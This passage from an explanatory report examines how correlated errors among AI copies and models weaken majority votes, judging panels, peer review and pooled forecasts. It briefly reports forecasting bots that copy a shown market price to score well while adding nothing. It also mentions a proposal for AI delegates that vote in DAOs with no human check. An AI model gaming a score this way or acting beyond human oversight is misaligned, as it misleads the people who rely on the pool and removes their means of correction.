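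The comparisons are good evidence that preference training makes copies of a model more alike, but they don't show that it makes a crowd of copies less accurate. A hypothetical model might favor the right answer on 60% of questions and the wrong one on 40%, and give its favored answer 75% of the time. A single sample would then be right 55% of the time, the correlation between samples would be 0.24, and the majority of a very large crowd would be right on 60% of questions. If training raised the 75% to 95%, a single sample would be right 59% of the time and the correlation would rise to 0.80, but the majority would still be right on 60% of questions. Adding copies would help less because each copy would already usually give the crowd's answer. The Tülu models became more accurate after preference training, from 64% to 67% at the smaller size and from 68% to 78% at the larger.

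The experiment also provides little evidence about similarity between different developers' models, since it compares a model only with itself. In a suggestive result, Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity across developers was stronger among instruction-tuned models. Hossain and colleagues found no such effect when they trained three small models from different developers with another preference method, GRPO. The average correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. But they trained for only 100 steps on about 200 examples, and the direction of the change depended on which models they included, so this is weak evidence either way.

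### Noise and shared error in numerical estimates

Estimates of quantities make it easier to see what copies have in common. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open models to 529 Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of things nobody has counted, such as the amount of coffee drunk at a conference. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of 1.

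They split each error into the model's overall bias, its average error on that particular problem, and the remaining noise of the individual answer. Only the noise differs between copies of a model, so only the noise cancels when their answers are averaged. The noise was nearly independent between copies, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.03, but there was little of it. For the median model, 91% of the variation in error came from the problem-specific part, which all copies share. Averaging thirty copies therefore reduced the error by only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each problem, the same averaging would have reduced it by at least 74%.

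Different models shared errors too. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, pulling their answers towards about a million. After the researchers removed that trend, two models' average errors on each problem still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69. Models from the same family did not have distinguishably more similar errors than other models. The researchers flagged 5.5% of the problems for possible mistakes in the answer key, but removing those problems changed the shared error only slightly.

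### Temperature, roles and mixed models

The easiest way to make copies disagree is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Begin and colleagues raised it from 0.3 to 1.0, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54 and accuracy fell from 71% to 69%. At 1.5, the correlation was 0.21 and accuracy was 62%. The effective number is much higher at high temperature mainly because each copy is noisier, and averaging removes the noise that the setting added. In the Fermi study, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 quadrupled the spread of answers but changed the error of a ten-member team by at most about 1%.

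Giving agents different roles worked better in the market than varying their temperatures. Begin and colleagues gave ten agents roles such as skeptic, Bayesian and domain expert. The correlation between the agents fell from 0.60 to 0.44 and market accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, although the margins of error overlap. Varying the agents' temperatures reduced the correlation to 0.45, but market accuracy was only 66.0%. Roles may help because they change how an agent approaches a question instead of just adding noise. Fortuna and Bertalanič got a similar result by giving each agent a different template for breaking down the problem. Error fell by 4.6%, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of methods tried.

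Letting agents talk to each other doesn't make their errors more independent. After three rounds of debate in the Fermi study, disagreement within teams had fallen by 93%, but the error that copies share had not changed.

Mixing models reduces correlation more reliably than any of these. The table compares copies of one model with different models and gives 1/ρ, the upper limit on the effective number, for each.

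| Study and task | ρ, copies of one model | Ceiling | ρ, different models | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, misconceptions | 0.68 | 1.5 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| Chen, models of similar accuracy | 0.80 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 2.4 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, Fermi problems | 0.91 | 1.1 | 0.59 | 1.7 |

Mixing different models reduces error slightly, but adding a weaker model can easily erase the gain. In the Fermi study, mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies of a single model. Yet none of 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of copies of the most accurate model. Among five-model mixtures, the team's error depended almost entirely on how accurate the members were, and hardly at all on how correlated they were.

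Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why with a simple identity. If two models wrongly accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance that both accept it is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint mistakes, where both accept the same false claim, from 9.8% to 8.2% of false claims. Improving both models so that each accepts only 17%, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces joint mistakes to 8.0%. Gorbett and colleagues observed the same drop in correlation when they paired models from different families instead of the same one, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. In their study, however, joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with a second type of classifier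 they rose slightly.

### Shared data, preference training or convergence

Preference training is the cause of similar errors with the best causal evidence, but that evidence covers only copies of one model. Even among copies, it can't be the whole cause, because Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.36 between samples from a Llama model that had not been fine-tuned.

Overlapping training text is the most plausible cause of similar errors across developers. Developers all draw on much the same public internet, which would explain why 15 models distort magnitudes in the same way and why sharing a developer often makes models' errors only slightly more similar. The evidence is indirect, because no one in these studies trained comparable models on separate bodies of text to see whether their errors diverged. Fortuna and Bertalanič point out that features of the questions could produce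 the same correlations.

There is good evidence that more capable AI systems make more similar errors. The pattern appears in the leaderboards, in Goel and colleagues' comparison across developers, and among the strong judges of 2026. It is harder to say that capability causes the similarity, because some of the similarity comes from stronger systems having fewer errors left and from flaws in the tests. Chen's correlations were higher on the easy benchmarks than on the hard one, which is consistent with this explanation.

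The market experiment is the most direct evidence on trading, but it is also the narrowest. It used a small 2024 model on 50 two-option questions per run, drawn from a test of popular misconceptions. Such questions are unusually likely to mislead every copy of the model at once. The Fermi study also included larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, but switched off their extended reasoning. The studies of stronger models also found substantial correlations in errors, but they used exam questions and judging tasks rather than markets.

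### How people compare

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. This comparison with people is the weakest part of the evidence, because the human range comes from earlier literature and not from the same questions.

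The measure also inflates the correlation between the models' errors, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Suppose two forecasters know nothing and independently give probabilities that average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, on questions that resolve yes half the time. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.92. If people had answered those 568 questions, their errors would also have included the shared outcomes, so their correlation might have been well above 0.3.

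Kohli's comparison is better because people and models answered the same questions. The models' errors were roughly two to five times as correlated as the people's. Kohli also tested whether difficulty was responsible, by grouping questions according to how much people disagreed about them. On the main dataset, difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent voters would have achieved.

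That figure may be too low, because the questions that divide people may not be the ones that models get wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 18 models and a group of human raters on the same kinds of problems, and found a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy across 19 categories. The models did best on mathematics and algorithms and worst on vision. If people and models fail on different questions, adding a few people to an AI crowd could make its errors more independent than adding another model would, provided the people are accurate enough.

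## Votes and judging panels made up of AI systems

AI developers often have a panel of language models vote on whether another model's answer is good, because asking people is slow and expensive. Researchers can check the majority's verdict against known answers to see how correlated errors affect a real vote.

### Nine judges from seven families

Kohli tested a panel of nine judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On two sets of 1,000 items, the judges read a pair of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. On a third set, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. For these three sets, the most common of 100 human answers counted as correct. On a fourth set, which had its own answer key, the judges chose the better of two chatbot answers. The panel's effective number was between 2.0 and 2.5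 on all four sets.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Kohli simulated the same judges voting independently. The simulation sorts the items into three groups by how much the human annotators disagreed. For each judge and group, it tabulates how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is correct. It then draws nine votes for every item, each independently from the matching table, takes the majority, and repeats this 10,000 times. On average, the simulated judges make as many mistakes as the real ones, and of the same kinds, but within a group they have no tendency to make them on the same items.

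| Task | Best judge | Majority vote | Weighted by accuracy | Dawid–Skene | Simulated independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 71.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 84.2% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.6% | 91.7% |
| Explanations | 91.2% | 88.7% | 88.7% | 89.5% | 96.3% |
| Chatbot answers | 95.5% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

On the first three sets, the real majority scored 8 to 22 points lower than the simulated one. The 94% on the first set is higher than the 87% that Condorcet's formula gives for nine judges who are right 67.5% of the time on average, because there are three possible labels and four correct votes win if the other five split three to two.

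Some of the shortfall comes from differences in how hard the items are for models, rather than from similarity among the judges. The simulation treats items with the same label in the same group as equally hard. When Kohli used ten groups instead of three, between 66% and 87% of the shortfall remained, depending on the dataset. The 22 points are therefore an upper estimate of what more varied judges could gain.

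The judges tended to make mistakes on the same items. On the first set, all nine were right on 290 items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same average accuracy would all be right on about 29 items and all wrong on practically none. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Ambiguous sentences account for some of this, but even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was only 2.7.

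Users can notice when a panel rarely disagrees, even if they don't know the right answers. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that with twenty independent advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost never wrong, yet each side gets at least two votes in 61% of cases. A panel that hardly ever splits on hard questions probably has fewer independent opinions than members.

### Reweighting the votes

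Kohli also tried two more sophisticated ways of combining the votes. One weights each judge by its accuracy on items with known answers. The other, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, doesn't require known answers. It estimates the correct labels from the votes, uses those labels to estimate each judge's error pattern, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Neither method closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset.

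The Dawid–Skene method assumes that judges err independently given the true label. When several judges share a mistake, the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy, which may be why it did worse than a simple majority vote on the first set. A third method gives less weight to judges whose errors overlap with others'. It closed 21% of the gap on the chatbot answers but did worse than a simple majority vote on the explanations.

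No weighting of the votes can correct an item that every judge got wrong. When the majority is wrong but at least one judge is right, fixed weights help only if the same judges are usually right in these cases.

The best judge was Qwen3-32B on the first set and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second, so a user who wanted to replace the panel with the best judge would need labelled examples of each task to identify it. Without them, the fair comparison is with an average judge, which the vote beat by 4.5 points on the first set.

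### Panels with weak members

The same distinction matters for *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, which put 305 four-option questions to 15 models. The majority vote was right 84.3% of the time. Four models did better, led by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.5%, but the vote beat the other eleven and the 15-model average of 74.6%. All votes counted equally, so models that scored below 60% had as much influence as Gemini.

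Shared errors also made the vote less reliable. A correct answer can win a four-option vote with well under half of the votes if the wrong votes are split among the other three options, but here the models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but this is weak evidence that voting wastes a large amount of knowledge. If 15 models guessed at random among four options, the chance that at least one would be right is 1 − 0.75^15, or 98.7%. Voting also couldn't have fixed some of the failures. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include.

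The models in Zhang's stock panel almost never disagreed. Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek made daily calls on 24 large US stocks between February and November 2026, and a call counted as right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next month. On the 177 occasions when all three made a call and the outcome was known, their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an average of 60.1% for a single model. A majority vote of three independent models with that accuracy would have been right 64.9% of the time. All three called Buy more than 95% of the time.

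The error correlation of 0.96 probably exaggerates how alike these models are, because Zhang doesn't count a Hold as a call. Claude made 1,109 calls, but all three models took a position on the same stock on the same day only 189 times. The models seem to have differed mostly over whether to act, which a Buy-or-Sell vote doesn't capture.

### A vote that beat every member

Voting worked better in *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (Liu, Wang and Shi, 2026), which used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide from audio whether a speaker at a city council meeting was an official or a member of the public. One version of the classifier got a fixed set of labelled example clips, another got clips of people who spoke at about the same time in the same meeting, and a third heard each speaker along with the speakers just before and after. The three versions classified about 84.7%, 86.7% and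 85.2% of 1,761 speakers correctly, and their majority vote about 87.7%. The majority vote's lead over the best version was about 18 speakers and could be chance (p = 0.097).

The three versions were almost equally accurate, which explains the result better than low correlation does. All three run on one model, and the rates at which they agree imply an error correlation of about 0.5, higher than among Kohli's judges. A majority of three overrules its best member only when the other two agree against it. On a yes-or-no question, the majority is therefore more accurate than that member only if the other two are right in more than half of such cases. This is plausible when the members' accuracies are within two points of each other and they have different evidence, but much less likely when one member is much more accurate than the others, as on Kohli's second set and in the Colombian law test.

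### Discussion before the vote

Panel members can also see each other's answers before they vote. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested this with teams of up to 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Each copy answered alone and then revised its answer twice. Each copy saw the others' answers in the debate condition, only its own earlier answer in the self-correction condition, and answers to unrelated questions in the placebo condition.

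When 30 copies of an AI model debated hard arithmetic problems, their final answers were as varied as an even split among 1.8 answers, compared with about 6 without debate. Agreement between the debating copies, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.51 to 0.78 over two rounds of revision, equivalent to removing a third of the remaining disagreement in each round.

Debate corrected more answers than it made wrong, but so did self-correction, in which a model reconsiders its answer without any peers. Accuracy on the arithmetic problems started at about 10% and rose by 16.4 percentage points with debate and 18.2 with self-correction. The two methods were within five points of each other on all three tasks. The benefit that people usually credit to discussion came from answering again, which takes much less computation. The correct answer could win these votes even though most single attempts missed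 it, because wrong answers to an open-ended arithmetic question are spread over many numbers.

Three to five self-correcting copies gave nearly all of the benefit of adding more on questions that one copy usually gets right, and about ten did so on harder questions. Kohli's panel levelled off just as early, with five judges giving 90% of the effective number of judges that nine gave. Mixing three model families helped more than any form of communication. It raised the upper limit on the variety of answers from 1.8 to 2.9 on the arithmetic problems and from 1.2 to 1.9 on exam questions.

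### AI note writers on X

The social network X uses Community Notes to add context to misleading posts. Contributors propose notes and rate them, and an algorithm displays a note if people who normally disagree with each other find it helpful. AI systems have been able to propose notes since September 2025, but only people rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) set out this division of labor in advance.

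The fullest figures on Community Notes come from the operator's own staff. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that one AI system, their Community Writer, proposed 41% of all notes in June 2026 and wrote 52% of those that the algorithm rated Helpful. Outsiders may run their own writers, but only 19 of the 65 accounts that applied were still active. Most AI-written notes therefore come from one program built on two versions of the Grok model.

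People still decide which notes appear, but software increasingly determines which notes they get to rate. The Community Writer drafts several notes per post, discards those its filters predict raters will reject, and may withdraw a published note after as few as three ratings. Its developers tune it to what raters have liked before, which is not the same as accuracy. If it overlooks a kind of misleading post, a note will appear only if somebody else writes one. Human writers still fill such gaps. Among posts with a Helpful note, 30% had no AI-written proposal and 42% had only AI-written ones. Miller and colleagues take the 42% as a sign that people saw no need for an alternative, but the AI system may often have been faster.

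*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), an outside test, found more mixed quality. The AI writer's notes reached Helpful status 13% of the time, compared with 18% for human notes. The AI writer was at a disadvantage because it submitted later, so its notes collected fewer ratings. It still outperformed 85% of individual human writers, probably because a skilled minority writes many of the successful human notes.

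X also runs a version in which an experienced contributor flags a post and a language model drafts the note. According to *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026), the model then revises its draft in response to raters' suggestions. Human ratings determine the note's status here too.

### AI-written peer reviews

At academic conferences, a few reviewers score each paper and senior committee members decide whether to accept it, so a review works much like a vote. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) examined all 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detector classed 21% of them as fully AI-generated. In these cases, an AI system rates the paper under a human reviewer's name.

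Baumann and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 of the papers. The two models' scores correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.14 for two human reviewers' scores on the same papers. Because these correlations are between scores rather than errors, the higher figure could mean that the models share a bias or that they judge quality more consistently.

The correlation between AI and human scores is a rough test of whether both measure the same quality. If they did, with independent noise, the correlation would be the square root of 0.49 × 0.14, or 0.26. GPT-5.1's scores matched that figure, but Claude's reached only 0.12. This suggests that at least Claude's scores reflect something human reviewers don't look for, though sixty papers are too few to be sure.

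Human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did across 8,015 papers that had both human and AI reviews. A randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average human score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 82% of the time, and a higher average AI score 71% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the committee saw the scores and may have discounted reviews that read like a chatbot's, and because acceptance is a poor measure of a paper's worth.

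Reviewers with similar preferences are also easier to exploit. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers to score higher with AI reviewers, without adding any new research, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points.

The AAAI conference officially added AI reviews to the human ones in 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants preferred the AI reviews on several criteria, including technical accuracy, but found them too long and poor at separating serious problems from minor ones. ICML let authors choose whether their reviewers could use language models. It then rejected 497 papers after hidden marks in the PDFs exposed reviewers who had agreed not to use language models but used them anyway.

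### AI delegates in online organisations

Decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) are online groups whose members hold tokens and vote on proposals, often about how to spend shared funds. Few members read every proposal, so an AI delegate that votes for them is appealing. The evidence on such delegates so far comes mostly from simulations.

In *DAO-AI* (2025), Capponi and colleagues had AI agents vote on 3,383 past proposals from eight large DAOs and compared their votes with the members' decisions. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the agreement as strong and concludes that language models can already approximate the median voter. But matching past outcomes shows that the agents can imitate an electorate, which doesn't mean they would choose well. Where most proposals pass, an agent can also match most outcomes simply by voting yes.

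Little live use has been documented. *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* (2026) mentions one network, UOMI, where agents cast votes on behalf of token holders under preset rules, but gives no figures on how many votes they cast or how they performed.

*QOC DAO* (2025) proposes letting AI agents make decisions without a human check. Each agent would represent a group of stakeholders and score a proposal against agreed criteria, and the combined score would be final. The design has no record of use. Assigning different stakeholders to copies of one model would probably not make their votes independent, since assigning roles removed only part of the correlation in the market experiment by Begin and colleagues.

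## Pooled forecasts when many forecasters are AI systems

Suppose 50 people forecast the turnout in an election. Each is typically off by 20 percentage points, and their errors are independent, so their average is typically off by 20/√50, or 2.8 points. An AI system that is typically off by only 10 points then joins the pool as many identical copies. With 50 copies, which hold half the weight, the average is typically off by 5.2 points. With 450 copies, which hold 90% of the weight, it is typically off by 9.0 points. That is more than three times the error of the people alone, although each copy is twice as accurate as a person, because the copies all make the same error and averaging them doesn't reduce it.

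The variance of the people's average is 400/50 = 8, and the variance of the AI's error is 100 however many copies there are. With weight w on the AI, the average is typically off by

√((1 − w)² · 8 + w² · 100).

The error is smallest when the AI's weight, w, is 8/108, or about 7%. The AI has a quarter of a person's variance, so it should count as much as four people, which is four parts in 54. At that weight the AI lowers the error slightly, to 2.7 points.

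If the people also share an error of 10 points, perhaps because they all trust the same poor poll, they are off by 10.4 points on their own. Giving the AI half the weight reduces this to 7.2 if its error is independent of theirs. But the AI may have relied on the same poll, so the last column of the table uses a correlation of 0.5 between its error and the people's shared error.

| Weight on the AI | People err independently | People share an error, AI doesn't | People share an error, AI partly shares it |
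|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 7% | 2.7 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 5.2 | 7.2 | 8.8 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.5 |

The same 50 copies therefore nearly double the error of one human crowd and cut another's by almost a third. Crowds with a shared error are more realistic. In the example, the shared error gives any two people's errors a correlation of 0.2, in the middle of the 0.1 to 0.3 range that Spiro took from earlier research on human forecasters. A study of about a million resolved questions and contracts, summarised in EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026), found that forecasting platforms generally matched event rates but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

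Many forecasting sites publish the median forecast instead of the mean. A few extreme forecasts barely move a median, but a majority of identical ones determines it. Once 51 copies of an AI system join 50 human forecasters, the median is exactly the AI's forecast.

### Fifteen models without a search engine

In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) tested a crowd made up only of models. He asked 15 of them for probabilities on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Five were small models that he ran locally, and ten were commercial models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini Pro. Every question had at least 75 traders and resolved between June 2024 and March 2026.

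A model's training data may include the answer to a question that has already resolved. Douven therefore ran his main test on the 94 questions that resolved after September 1, 2025, by which date all the models' training data had ended. He prompted the models to rely on their training and not to search the web.

Simple pooling did worse than answering 50% to every question, which would have given a Brier score of 0.25. The mean of the 15 forecasts scored 0.313 and the median 0.343. The mean was on the right side of 50% for 51% of the questions. The models' forecasts contained almost no information about these events, and most of the models gave overconfident forecasts.

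Douven then trained two programs on 160 earlier questions to combine the forecasts. One was a logistic regression, which gives each model a fixed weight. The other was a small neural network, which can also use interactions between models. On the 94 later questions, the regression scored 0.241 and the network 0.264, both better than every individual model and every simple pool.

Learned weights can do something that a plain average can't, which is to use a forecaster's mistakes. For two unbiased forecasters with typical errors σ₁ and σ₂ and an error correlation of ρ, the best weight on the second is

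(σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂).

If the second forecaster is less accurate, this weight is positive when ρ is below σ₁/σ₂ and negative when ρ is above it. For example, suppose the forecasters have errors of 10 and 20 points with a correlation of 0.7. The plain average is off by 14 points, worse than the better forecaster alone. The best weights are 1.18 for the better forecaster and −0.18 for the weaker one, which reduce the error to 9.6 points. The weaker forecaster exaggerates mistakes that both make, so moving the better forecast away from the weaker one corrects some of its error.

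Douven's regression gave nine of the 15 models negative weights. The size of a model's weight correlated with how independent its errors were (a rank correlation of 0.48) and hardly at all with its accuracy. Douven concludes that the programs work by using differences between the models' errors rather than by picking out the best models. This is plausible, but with only 15 models a correlation of 0.48 could be due to chance.

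Much of the improvement over the plain mean probably also came from removing overconfidence. Douven searched for a short formula that imitates the neural network and found one that subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and passes the difference through the logistic function. Since the difference lies between −1 and 1, the result always lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Even though this rule can't stray far from 50%, it scored 0.243 on the 94 questions, nearly as well as the best program. However, Douven derived it from data that included about half of those questions.

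The learned pools gave a randomly chosen true statement a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one 63% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for the plain mean.

### Memory that looks like foresight

Testing AI forecasters on old questions risks measuring their recall of training data instead of their ability to forecast, so the precaution about training dates mattered greatly. On Douven's original set of 208 questions, most of which resolved before some models' training ended, the small models' average had a Brier score 35.8% higher than the commercial models' average. On the 94 later questions, the gap was 8.9%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 70% of the questions that resolved before its training data ended and on 44% of the others.

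The commercial models may still reason better than the small ones, since neither group had much to reason from without news. A test like this measures how well models forecast from old knowledge alone. It is useful for spotting contamination but gives little evidence of how well an AI forecaster would do if it read the news daily.

The market remained much more accurate than the models. Manifold's closing prices had a Brier score of 0.098 on the 208 questions, while the mean of the 15 models scored 0.266 (lower is better). Closing prices reflect news that the models never saw, so Douven also compared each model with the market price on the date that model's training data ended. The models' Brier scores were still 1.6 to 2.6 times as high as the market's.

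This matching is less fair for the newest models. About three quarters of the questions had resolved by August 2025, when these models' training data ended, so the "matched" price for those questions was the closing price. The three GPT models give a cleaner comparison, because only 27 questions had resolved by their cutoff in September 2024. The market still led, scoring 0.204 at that date against 0.328 to 0.347 for the GPT models. Part of that lead also comes from the models' overconfidence, since they would have done better by always answering 50%.

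AI crowds did better in an earlier study. Douven reports that Schoenegger and colleagues, in a 2024 paper, took the median of 12 models' forecasts on 31 questions in a live tournament and could not distinguish its accuracy from that of 925 people. With 31 questions, only a large difference would have shown up. Douven adds that the people were volunteers who forecast at one point in time, whereas traders in a market react to news and to one another. He considers the market much harder to beat.

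### AI forecasters against the best people in 2026

AI systems that can search and that combine several models do far better than Douven's crowd. The main public comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every two weeks it poses 500 yes-or-no questions about events that haven't happened yet, so the systems can't have memorised the answers. Half the questions concern data series such as share prices, and half come from prediction platforms. ForecastBench compares the systems with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments.

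Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the best model on ForecastBench had an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 in October 2025, against the superforecasters' 0.081. Models had already overtaken the general public. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading one, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and pools several models' forecasts. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms.

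The comparison is weakest on the human side. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters' scores come from a single round in 2024, while the AI entries keep improving. Good Judgment has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasts, but the objection is sound, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same caveat. The two groups answered different questions two years apart, so comparing their scores depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

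Metaculus avoids this problem by giving bots and its paid professional forecasters, the Pros, the same questions in the same season. The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pro team's. A score of −20 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did.

| Season | Score of the ten-bot team against the Pros |
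|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a summer gap far too small to distinguish from zero (p = 0.935). Individual Pros still have a slight edge. Four of the ten beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

Open competitions have produced similar results. De Neufville (2026) noted in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August bots held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament mainly for people. He works with Preseen, a company that enters such bots, but a year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people. Alexander (2026) concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, in November, that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions,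 and that general-purpose models are about six months behind the specialised systems.

In the same Metaculus data, the near-tie came from a team of ten selected bots. When Wilson pooled all 274 bots from the summer tournament, the score fell to −12.08, which means about 11% less probability on the true outcome. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reports the same pattern for the spring tournament. Teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and performance declined as teams grew beyond ten, levelling off at around 50.

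Metaculus picks the ten bots on its team by their record on questions that the Pros don't answer, so hindsight doesn't explain the team's success. The extra bots were less accurate, and many were also similar to each other. In the spring, Metaculus itself ran more than 60 of the 173 bots, all with the same prompt but different models. The tournament results don't separate the effect of weak bots from that of similar ones, but both would make the pooled forecasts worse on a site that gave every bot one vote.

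If an AI team is as accurate as a team of Pros, its forecast should get as much weight as the whole team's, not one person's. The benefit of combining the two forecasts depends on how similar their errors are. If they are equally accurate, averaging them reduces the typical error by 13% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, but by only 5% when it is 0.8.

### Bots that return the crowd's own forecast

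An AI forecaster can get an excellent score by copying a crowd's or market's existing forecast. Bastani and colleagues found this on ForecastBench, which shows competitors a recent market price from a prediction platform for each question. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and were identical to them on 26 of 122 questions.

Copying the published forecast doesn't hurt a bot's own score, but it harms the pool. Suppose a site publishes the mean forecast, bots hold 90% of the weight, and each bot resubmits the latest published figure. If news leads all the people to raise their forecasts from 40% to 60%, the published mean rises only to 42%, then to 43.8% after the bots copy it. Each round closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so the pool takes seven rounds to get halfway to the people's new forecast. If the site publishes a median instead and most of the forecasts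 are copies, the published figure doesn't move at all.

Small errors also build up. Let the bots add a common lean of b points each time they copy, and let w be their share of the weight. The published mean A then settles where A = (1 − w)P + w(A + b), with P the people's own average, which gives

A = P + wb/(1 − w).

A one-point lean produces a nine-point error when AI systems make up 90% of forecasters, and a one-point error when they make up 50%. The site shows hundreds of forecasters in close agreement, although only the people have made forecasts.

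We can't directly measure how common copying is, but *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 423,396 ForecastBench forecasts, comes close. It uses the benchmark's scale, on which always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The institute runs its own baseline models on identical questions with and without the market price in the prompt, and they scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the models' changes to the price made a good forecast slightly worse overall.

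Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than they would have by copying the market price they were shown. Cassi's system (76.6) and the superforecasters (75.6) did clearly better than copying. Dominus also reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, but this overstates the case a little. The test uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompts, so even an entry that copied the prompt's price exactly would tend to do worse.

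Some leading anonymous entries match the market to within half a percentage point on 40% to 67% of questions. This doesn't prove that they copied the market, because half the questions have a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where any sensible forecaster would land close to it. The superforecasters also had the prices, and one of them wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

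### Whether AI forecasts add anything to a price

An AI's forecast is useful to a pool to the extent that it improves the prediction of someone who already knows the price. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) measured this improvement on 25 rounds of ForecastBench. It compared how much probability two statistical models gave to what happened, one using the price alone and the other using both the price and the AI's forecast. Because any extra variable improves the fit a little by chance, the study subtracts the gain expected from chance.

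The language models' forecasts raised the probability assigned to the true outcome by about 0.1% per question (0.001 nats, or units of natural logarithm). This gain did not grow between 2024 and 2026, although the models became much more accurate. Superforecasters raised the probability by roughly 9% (about 0.09 nats).

The human figure comes from 23 people and 56 questions in a single round, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The result for the models is more certain, but it mostly describes models with basic prompts. A model that can't look anything up is unlikely to have information that the market price doesn't already reflect. Outside entries with research tools did slightly better, though Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, considers that difference fragile.

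*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a more encouraging example, a system that searches news sources, uses a supervising model to reconcile several forecasts of the same event, and corrects for typical biases. It was less accurate than the market on questions from busy prediction markets, but a blend of its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than the market alone. This is consistent with the formula for two forecasters, which gives the less accurate forecast a positive weight whenever the correlation between their errors is below the better forecast's typical error divided by the worse one's. If the market is typically off by 10 points and the AI by 15, adding the AI's forecast helps as long as the correlation is under 0.67.

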